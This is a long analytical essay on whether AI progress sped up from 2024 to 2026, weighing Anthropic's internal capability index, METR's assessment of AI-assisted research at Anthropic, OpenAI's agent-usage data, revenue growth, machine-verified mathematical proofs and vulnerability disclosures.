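Progress has sped up since 2024, but larger training runs crossing hidden thresholds are a poor explanation for most of the improvement in OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2025. Most of the experiments vary pre-training, which hardly changed at OpenAI in those years.

Reinforcement learning (RL) could also have thresholds. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has less than a 1% chance of containing a success for training to strengthen. If it solves the problem once in 20 attempts, the chance is 96%. A modest improvement in the underlying model could thus make a whole class of problems suddenly learnable. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes reasoning models shifting from following procedures to planning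 strategically as developers scale up RL. That is consistent with a threshold, but a description of finished models can't establish that one caused the shift. To test this, researchers would need to repeat RL training many times from base models of slightly different strength, as Zhao and colleagues did with small models. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect that hints could help make RL more predictable too, but they have so far tested only models that had already finished training.

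## Evidence from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders usually see a model only when its developer releases it, and have to guess how it was developed from benchmark scores and release dates. In 2026 Anthropic let METR study models it had not released, and OpenAI published data on how its researchers use AI. This evidence is hard to check, but it is some of the best on whether progress sped up again after 2024 and whether AI systems now help build better ones faster.

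### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Its system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, placed both models on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The AECI includes internal benchmarks and has its own scale.

On the system card's chart, Opus 4.6 scores roughly 153 and Mythos Preview roughly 161. Anthropic's best score had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. The 8-point gain took two months, compared with about six at the earlier rate.

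Anthropic then estimated how much the rate had changed and got two very different answers, depending on where it placed the break between the old trend and the new one.

| Break placed at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The two dates are less than three months apart, but the choice between them matters a lot because nearly all of the departure from the trend came from one model. A line fitted to the eight earlier models on Anthropic's frontier rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of trend. A line with a break has to gain those 5.8 points between the break and 7 April, so a later break requires a steeper line. Here is a simplified version of the calculation.

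| New rate begins | Extra points per year needed | New rate compared with old |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months before Mythos Preview | 35 | 3.6 times |
| 4.5 months before | 15 | 2.1 times |
| 12 months before | 6 | 1.4 times |

Anthropic's ratios differ somewhat from these because it fitted its lines to all the models, not just the last one. But the higher ratio still depends mostly on one score and the day Anthropic announced it. If the company had waited another month, the ratio in the first row would have been 2.4 instead of 3.6. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the new slope would continue.

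Nine days later Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line, well within the usual scatter. This didn't change the slope estimates, since Mythos Preview still held the company's record, but it is relevant to the cause. If Anthropic had found methods that improved everything it trained, Opus 4.7 should probably have benefited too, unless the company had settled the model's design too early to use them.

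One possible explanation is Mythos Preview's size. Leaked material had described it as part of a new tier of models, larger than Opus. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that Anthropic had used around 10²⁷ FLOP to train it, roughly in line with Epoch AI's long-run trend in training compute for leading models at that date. A company can move to a much larger model only occasionally, so if this explanation is right, progress should have returned to its earlier rate with the next models.

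Anthropic instead attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm that they'd had no significant help from AI. It shared more detail with outside reviewers but not with the public. Under either account, Mythos Preview is not an early product of AI systems improving themselves.

Ramez Naam and Gary Marcus doubted that there had been much of a jump, and put Mythos Preview near the trend on Epoch's public index. To place it, Naam used a Claude model to convert AECI scores into ECI scores. That conversion is shaky, and the score for at least one older model on his chart doesn't match the published one. But his conclusion has held up fairly well, because Claude Fable 5, released in June from the same line of models, left the public frontier about on trend.

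Both sides could be right, because the AECI trend compares Anthropic's models with its earlier ones, while the ECI frontier tracks the best model from any company. If a company had fallen slightly behind, its new model could score well above the company's own trend and only match the frontier trend.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Looking at more models is the only real way to tell a one-time jump from a new rate of progress, and METR saw some of them early. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

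They held about 15 interviews with staff. According to METR's own summary, which Zvi quotes at length, they also saw:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and answers
- the compute used in each kind of training
- past gains in the efficiency of pre-training and RL
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- spending on AI agents, and staff surveys about their usefulness

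METR estimated that AECI scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. That conclusion is a judgement based partly on evidence METR couldn't publish, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

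The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out some sources of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR tried other reasonable ways of doing the analysis. A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

With models from all developers included, METR got a lower ratio of 1.4, which is the result that matters most for the frontier as a whole. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Catching up could also produce a difference like this. If the industry's best score rises by 15 points in a year, and a company starts 5 points behind and ends level, that company gains 20 points, a third more than the frontier. Its customers would see faster progress, but the frontier would not have sped up.

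### From one step to a faster rate

Anthropic had built several stronger models in the six months before METR's report without releasing them. The Indian Express, using METR's codenames, reports that Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Zvi thinks these internal models rule out the view that progress jumped at Mythos Preview but otherwise continued at the same rate. He had always doubted that view, though he notes that one could still argue for it from the public models alone.

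The next table compares a one-time jump of 6 AECI points with a rate of progress that became 1.9 times as fast in October 2025. It assumes the earlier rate was 13.6 points a year.

| Date | Points above the old line after one step | Points above the old line at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 6 | 6 |
| July 2026 | 6 | 9 |
| October 2026 | 6 | 12 |

No analysis of the scores could have distinguished the two in April, but by October they were 6 points apart, a gap as large as the original surprise.

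The estimated ratios are also evidence against a single step. If Mythos Preview had been a one-off, later models would have improved at the old rate, and the estimated change of rate would have shrunk to about 1.4 by October as the same 6 points were spread over more months. Instead, Anthropic's April estimate of 1.86, with the break at Opus 4.5, was very close to METR's 1.9 half a year later. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7 in the meantime, and METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate of 4.28 is no longer worth considering.

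Unreleased models complicate dating because a developer finishes a model some time before releasing it, so old and new models should be dated the same way. If an analyst dated the old ones by release and the new ones by the end of training, three months earlier, fifteen months of progress would appear as one year on the chart, and progress would seem 1.25 times as fast even if the rate had not changed. That error could explain some of a 1.9-fold increase, but not most of it.

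Evidence from outside Anthropic provides a little support. Claude Fable 5.2 appeared four days after METR's report and beat the ECI record, about five months ahead of Epoch AI's trend. We would expect this if Anthropic had been holding much stronger models, but it is only one model, and the ECI and the AECI probably share many tests.

The finding also surprised experts. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR had reason to expect little change, since research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out and progress had depended on larger training runs. A marked acceleration would therefore need a large increase in some other input.

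### How much of the acceleration AI caused

AI labour is the obvious candidate for that other input. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic kept using more compute, which still contributed to progress, but its compute growth didn't speed up enough to explain the faster rise in scores.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called the number very uncertain. The 80% is a share of the increase in speed, not of the research itself. If Anthropic now improves its models at twice the old rate, AI would account for 0.8 of the added 1.0, and without AI the company would still be moving at 1.2 times the old rate. If Anthropic is instead moving at 1.3 times the old rate, AI would account for about 0.24 of the added 0.3.

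AI's share also seems to have grown. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview as the work of people. Human ideas, and perhaps a bigger model, could therefore have driven the trend at first, and AI assistance later. If so, the trend stayed fairly straight partly by luck.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps people work faster and does little of the research entirely on its own. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make major advances by itself in the most important training work, but that researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting this might soon change.

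Even with training compute ruled out, AI isn't the only possible explanation. A company can also hire more researchers, give them more compute for experiments, or happen to have more good ideas than usual that year. METR had data on several of these factors, and may have been able to dismiss some of them with evidence that isn't public. The published material gives readers good reason to think that AI helped, but no way to arrive at 80%.

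### Why staff surveys don't settle it

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated how much AI multiplied their productivity. Among the 130 who chose to answer about Mythos Preview, the average was about 4x. The Indian Express reports an average of around 12x for the most capable internal model in October, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Even accurate answers wouldn't equal the speed-up in progress, because research also needs compute. If ten people can each write experiments twelve times as fast but share the same chips, most of the experiments will wait. A simple formula for this is

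speed-up in progress = (speed-up in people's work)^*α*

where *α* is 1 if only people's work matters and 0 if it doesn't matter at all. When the poll gave 4, Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large, which implies an *α* of about 0.19. Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, which implies an *α* of about 0.40. The table applies both to the three polls.

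| Model staff were using | Reported productivity | Speed-up in progress on Anthropic's April estimate | Speed-up on Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4 times | 1.3 times | 1.75 times |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Best internal model, October | about 12 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |

The October poll is thus compatible with almost any speed-up from modest to nearly threefold. METR described the surveys and interviews as consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, which is true, but they are also consistent with many other speed-ups. Tripling the reported productivity changes the estimated speed-up less than switching from one estimate of *α* to the other.

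According to Infobae, METR judged the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to an earlier survey's small sample, its coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

METR's scepticism comes partly from its own trial in early 2025, which Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They thought AI had made them 20% more productive, but the tasks took them 19% longer with it. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to doubt people's sense of their own speed. If people still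 overestimate in the same proportion, a reported 12 is really about 8, still a big gain. People used to handing several jobs at once to agents may misjudge the effect by much more.

### Problems with the baseline and the tests

A ratio of 1.9 can come from fast recent progress or slow earlier progress. METR listed an unusually low growth rate at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 as one reason its estimate could be wrong. If the company's normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR used, the ratio would fall to about 1.6. The figure of 1.4 for all developers is a mild reason to take this possibility seriously.

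The AECI also measures tasks that software or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's concern that the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks. AI help could make this bias worse. An agent can try hundreds of small changes and keep those that raise a score, so it speeds up research most where a good score exists. If Anthropic's staff use agents this way, its models would improve fastest on the kind of test the index uses.

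METR also noted saturation as a weakness in Anthropic's benchmarks. Saturation adds error to the newest scores, which are needed to tell whether the rate of progress sped up or progress jumped once.

METR could also have underestimated the acceleration, for three reasons listed in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of the report. Some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months, automating more research tasks could speed up progress, and the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the world. These points have about as much public evidence behind them as the ones on the other side.

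### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and used it heavily, so METR had to publish without most of the evidence it had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

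METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of its models. It depends on companies for access and acknowledged that criticising the redactions might reduce its future access. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic also refused a small number of data requests and, partway through, dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. METR's report is therefore closer to a well-placed observer's account than to a study that others could repeat, though none of this is a reason to think METR invented its result.

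Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the day of publication in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would report its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.

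Anthropic's earlier statements were cautious, which counts against the suspicion that it wanted to look fast because it was about to sell shares to the public. In its public risk report in August, it acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

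The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so "about two" would have been more informative. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

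### What OpenAI's figures add

OpenAI has published more about its researchers' daily work than Anthropic, but it has not let outsiders estimate a change in rate in the same way. In its November report, OpenAI said that agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the results by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing software to serve models to users.

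This unevenness makes the headline rise harder to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents. For example, if agents always complete 79% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones, their average success rate rises from 30% to 46% when the share of easy tasks grows from 10% to 39%, even though the agents have not improved. Researchers may instead have started giving agents harder tasks as they came to trust them, in which case the true improvement is larger than the figures imply. Testing agents on the same set of tasks every few months would avoid this problem.

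In September, Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the November figures, which show the success rate doubling on the shorter tasks and nearly tripling on tasks of four to eight hours. He could still be right, but only if changes in the mix of tasks explain almost all of the rise at both lengths.

Use of agents grew much faster than their success rate. By October the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. Each researcher ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. These figures measure how much work OpenAI gives its agents, but a researcher who runs sixteen at once may throw most of the results away. In September, OpenAI wrote that the overall pace of progress probably would not keep up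 with its measures of activity.

OpenAI measures output with its own version of the ECI. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year on that index since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 a year for the public frontier since late 2024, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The ratio, less than 1.2, isn't directly comparable with METR's 1.9, because it compares one company's progress with the whole industry's rather than with that company's own past, and because the two indices use different tests. Still, 16.4 would be surprisingly low if AI had doubled the pace of progress at every leading developer.

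OpenAI's staff value the agents. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep their coding agents. These answers are hypothetical, but they are more informative than an answer like "twelve times as productive" because people had to name something they would give up.

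When OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from, they mostly credited people. Pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said their idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every central idea. Staff also complained that agents lacked research judgement and produced sloppy work that needed close checking.

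### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI that speeds up AI research doesn't necessarily produce runaway progress. Each advance makes research faster, but it also uses up the easier ideas, so the next advance takes more work. If each step needs *h* times as much research as the last, and makes research *g* times as fast, then

time for the next step = time for the last step × *h* / *g*

Suppose the first step takes 12 months and each further step needs 1.5 times as much research. The table gives the months per step for three values of *g*.

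| Step | *g* = 1.2 | *g* = 1.5 | *g* = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 19 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 23 | 12 | 7 |

In the first column, progress slows down even though AI makes research 20% faster at every step. Without outside help, the steps get shorter only when *g* is larger than *h*. But companies also buy more chips and hire more people each year, so progress can speed up for a while even if the feedback alone would die out.

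We can't tell from METR's doubling which column is closest to the truth. A company could double its pace by giving its researchers much better tools once, then stay at the new rate indefinitely. If the feedback were self-sustaining, the rate would keep rising as the models improved, and faster than growth in compute and staff could explain. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

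The two companies' data suggest that generating good ideas is the most important step to track. Agents already write much of the code and look after the experiments, and as they take over more of that work, the pace of research depends more on what people still have to do. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and the other 10% took as long as before, research would be ten times as fast, and it couldn't get any faster until AI helped with the remaining 10%. This is why the early signs from OpenAI's pre-training team matter, though they come from a few researchers' recollections of a single model.

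## Revenue, use and research results outside the tests

If AI models have been improving faster since 2024, this should show in what customers pay, how much work gets done and which problems get solved. There are signs of it in all three, but they are changing at very different speeds. AI developers' revenue has grown faster each year, while the share of firms using AI has risen slowly. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the most famous open problem in mathematics.

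### Revenue

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd called revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A developer can tune a model to a test, but customers who don't find the model useful will stop paying. He added up the revenue of the leading developers, leaving out Google's Gemini because its revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

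Total revenue growth can speed up like this even if no company's growth does. Suppose that each year Company A triples its revenue and the much smaller Company B multiplies its revenue by ten.

| Year | Company A | Company B | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 270 | 100 | 370 | 3.7 times |
| 2 | 810 | 1,000 | 1,810 | 4.9 times |
| 3 | 2,430 | 10,000 | 12,430 | 6.9 times |

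Total revenue grows at the average of the two companies' growth rates, weighted by their shares of revenue at the start of the year. As Company B's share rises, the average moves from near threefold towards tenfold. Todd thinks something similar happened with OpenAI, which had been growing three- to fourfold a year, and Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold.

This could explain the rise from 3.2 to 4.7, but it doesn't fully explain the 8. At those growth rates, Anthropic would have needed about 70% of the two companies' revenue at the start of 2026 to produce eightfold growth, but Todd wrote as though it had not yet reached half. Anthropic's growth had also sped up. Todd's figures imply that its revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised rate of 81-fold (3⁴ = 81). At its usual tenfold a year, it would have grown about 1.8-fold that quarter. Todd doubted that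 the faster growth could last, because there wasn't enough computing capacity to serve so many new customers.

Anthropic's growth will have to slow towards the market's rate if most of its new customers are leaving OpenAI, because it will run out of customers to win. If the growth comes mostly from new spending, the whole industry could move to a faster trend. Elliot Stewart of Epoch AI reported in October that Anthropic was earning $65 billion a year and OpenAI $40 billion. Since Anthropic now has most of the two companies' combined revenue, the next year of results should help distinguish between these explanations.

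Revenue is also an imperfect measure of ability because prices change. David Roodman and Luke Emberson, two of Stewart's colleagues, found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter over three years, or roughly 13-fold a year. If customers kept buying the same ability, their use could grow tenfold while their spending fell. In practice, many move to newer, more expensive models. A good product can also raise revenue sharply without research speeding up or slowing down. Todd also looked at the rental price of AI chips, which normally falls by about 30% a year but had risen by 30% in four months. He wasn't sure whether this was a lasting change or a temporary one caused by Anthropic's agent tools.

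### Firms, profits and software releases

Adoption has grown much more slowly. The share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, or about 1.35-fold a year, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). But the Census counts each firm once, however much it uses AI, so revenue can grow quickly while the share of firms barely moves if existing users do much more with AI. Stewart also reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, which fits this explanation.

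McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. That share is poor evidence about the pace of AI progress, because a company whose gain grew from 0.1% of profit to 5% would give the same answer in both years.

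Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. The first two figures are compatible if writing code was only part of the work behind a release. If coding had been 36% of that work and became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. The lack of a matching rise in downloads is harder to explain. The extra software may have been less useful, or people may have only so much time to try new programs.

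### Epoch AI's own work as a trial

Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from the organisation's work. According to Mantell and Stewart, the tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research project design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt per task and no human help.

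Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first place, but no model reliably met Epoch AI's standard. The best models did well at coding and data analysis but worse at designing informative experiments or interpreting the results. Models that anyone can download struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

The trial is small, and pass-or-fail grading doesn't show improvement below the pass mark. In Hong's November trial, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short, although the top score on the ECI had risen by 5 points in the meantime. The newer models' drafts may have been noticeably better but still not good enough, or there may have been no real improvement. Blind ratings of the drafts would show which. The models also had to work alone and had only one attempt, which is harder than most office use, where someone can read a draft and ask for changes.

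### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems avoid a common weakness of benchmarks, because a model can't have memorised an answer that no one had. Software can also check mathematical results unusually easily, so they are better evidence that models can reason their way to something new than that they can do ordinary work.

In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude made progress on a question related to the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* rightly reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he developed with Claude.

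The Navier–Stokes problem, which came between the two, is whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by an internal system that it can, because the velocity can become infinite in a finite time. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the system ran about 10,000 agents at once and reached the solution after 88 hours. If all the agents ran throughout, their combined running time was about 100 years.

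Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the problem solved on the day of the announcement, but the verification was less advanced than the headline suggests. OpenAI supplied a version of its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. In late November, HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* reported that mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but had not fully vetted it. One difficulty with any Lean proof is confirming that the formal statement matches the original problem. There was also a dispute over credit, because Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been studying related fluid problems. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that Buckmaster had Lean-verified proofs of three results and held back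 a fourth until its verification finished.

Outsiders confirmed the Riemann proof much faster, although it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after Alpöge's release, the communities certified four things:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
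- The code compiles, as dozens of people had found on their own machines.
- The theorem that Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- The proof is valid, according to several checkers in different programming languages.

Sutherland (2026) logged his own checks at MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because a proof with an extra assumption can also compile. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but the checkers themselves are ordinary programs that follow fixed rules, and other people ran them too. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that a bug in one version of Lean's core checker is unlikely to be in another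 version written in a different language.

| Claim | Announced | State of verification |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes flows can break down (OpenAI) | 8 September 2026 | Proof in Lean from OpenAI; appeared correct in late November, but not fully vetted |
| Riemann Hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November 2026 | Independently machine-checked |
| Generalised Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions (Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November 2026 | Outside the communities' certificate |
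| VP is not equal to VNP (Anthropic) | November 2026 | Unconfirmed |

The last claim concerns an algebraic problem related to P versus NP. Zvi lists it as proved, but he mentions it only briefly and cites no independent check. In October OpenAI also published 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors, so they shouldn't all count as verified discoveries.

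Machine checking can establish that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why. The Fields medallist James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the Riemann proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines. That should make it easier to understand.

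Steady gains in ability could produce a sudden move from "no closer" in August to a verified proof in November, because a proof fails until its last step works, as with the ten-step answers in the experiments on emergence. The amount of effort also varied. A company that uses a century of agent time on one problem may succeed with a model that would have failed with much less. Alpöge also steered Claude towards a promising approach, so the result doesn't measure what the model could do alone. Still, it is strong evidence that the models' near-perfect scores on FrontierMath don't reflect only familiarity with test questions. A better measure of pace would be the number of independently verified results each year, at a fixed cost, from a list of problems chosen in advance.

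### The rise in disclosed software flaws

In June 2026, 21 notable organisations published around 1,500 serious software flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). A later count by Epoch AI (2026) gives about 1,550, more than three times the earlier record. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos Preview could find such flaws on its own. Companies including Microsoft, Google and Apple were already using it for this through a programme called Project Glasswing.

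The timing makes it very likely that AI caused much of the rise, but the size of the rise doesn't measure how much the model improved, because these companies had also started searching much harder. Thousands of extra engineers searching the same code would have found more flaws without any engineer becoming more skilled. Old software also contains a backlog of flaws built up over years, so the first thorough search should produce a burst of reports, followed by a decline even if models keep getting better at finding flaws.

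Changes in reporting can also raise the counts. The notes to Epoch AI's (2026) tracker give the example of Linux, which gained the right to issue its own entries in February 2024 and began assigning them to thousands of existing bug fixes. The counts also don't measure attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* separates finding a weakness from working out how to exploit it, and only the first appears in disclosure figures.

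### Why effects don't keep pace with ability

Small improvements may be worth nothing to a user until they pass a threshold. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and checking an AI's attempt takes 20 minutes. If the attempt is wrong, the person has to do the task anyway.

expected time = 20 + (1 − chance of success) × 60 minutes

At a success rate of 30%, using the AI takes 62 minutes on average, slightly longer than working without it. At 60% it takes 44 minutes, and at 90% it takes 26. A benchmark would show all of the progress from zero to 30%, but a sensible worker would not use the AI over that range and would then start using it constantly. Zvi reports that purchases made through AI agents rose 80-fold in three months, and suggests that agents had just become helpful enough for ordinary consumers. The base was so small that even this rise hardly affects the economy.

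Price creates a second threshold. If an agent costs $300 to run on a job worth $30, nobody will use it. If prices kept falling at the recent rate, the same job would cost about $23 a year later. Use could then rise from nothing to a great deal even if the best model had not become more capable.

Employers also have to connect a model to their files, decide what it may do on its own and train people to work with it. New employees need some of this setup too, but they learn from their mistakes. Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that models showed little sign of learning from theirs when they played the same complex board game repeatedly. An employer may therefore have to keep supplying context that a person would have picked up in the first month.

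Once a model produces a result, reviewers, customers and regulators still need time to check it or put it to use, and a faster model doesn't shorten that time. OpenAI's system took 88 hours to reach its Navier–Stokes proof and another 17 to formalise and check it in Lean. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for its million-dollar prize require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny. The time people need also limits AI research inside the laboratories.

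### What would count against faster progress

Given these delays, a slow rise in the Census figure is weak evidence against acceleration. The figure would probably keep rising slowly for years whether models stopped improving or began improving twice as fast.

Repeated trials on real work would be much stronger evidence. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes choosing tasks that people do regularly and periodically checking how much AI has improved at them. Suppose the ECI frontier rose twice as fast for a year, but experts who judged drafts without knowing which model wrote them saw no more improvement than in the previous year. That would suggest the speed-up was mostly limited to the kinds of task in the index.

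Customers' choices could also count against the claim. If new models set records but buyers with plenty of money kept using the old ones, the test gains would not be worth much to them. A return to three- or fourfold revenue growth would be more ambiguous, since a chip shortage or a price war could cause it. It would count more strongly against the claim if computing capacity was plentiful and prices were stable.

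Discoveries could show that AI progress has accelerated only on some kinds of work. A machine can check the answers in mathematics and in the search for software flaws, so results there share the benchmarks' strongest bias, which is toward tasks that can be checked automatically. If models kept producing verified results in those fields for several years while experimental scientists and engineers found little use for them, the evidence would support acceleration only on work with quick, automatic checks.

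## Forecasts and claims of a plateau compared with what followed

Forecasts are a better test of surprise than patterns found in scores afterward, because forecasters have to commit to a number before the results come in. If scores repeatedly exceed careful forecasts, progress was faster than informed people expected. That doesn't prove the pace changed, since the forecasters may have misjudged a steady trend.

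### The 2021 forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to how accurate their probabilities are. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results.

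| Benchmark | Content | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

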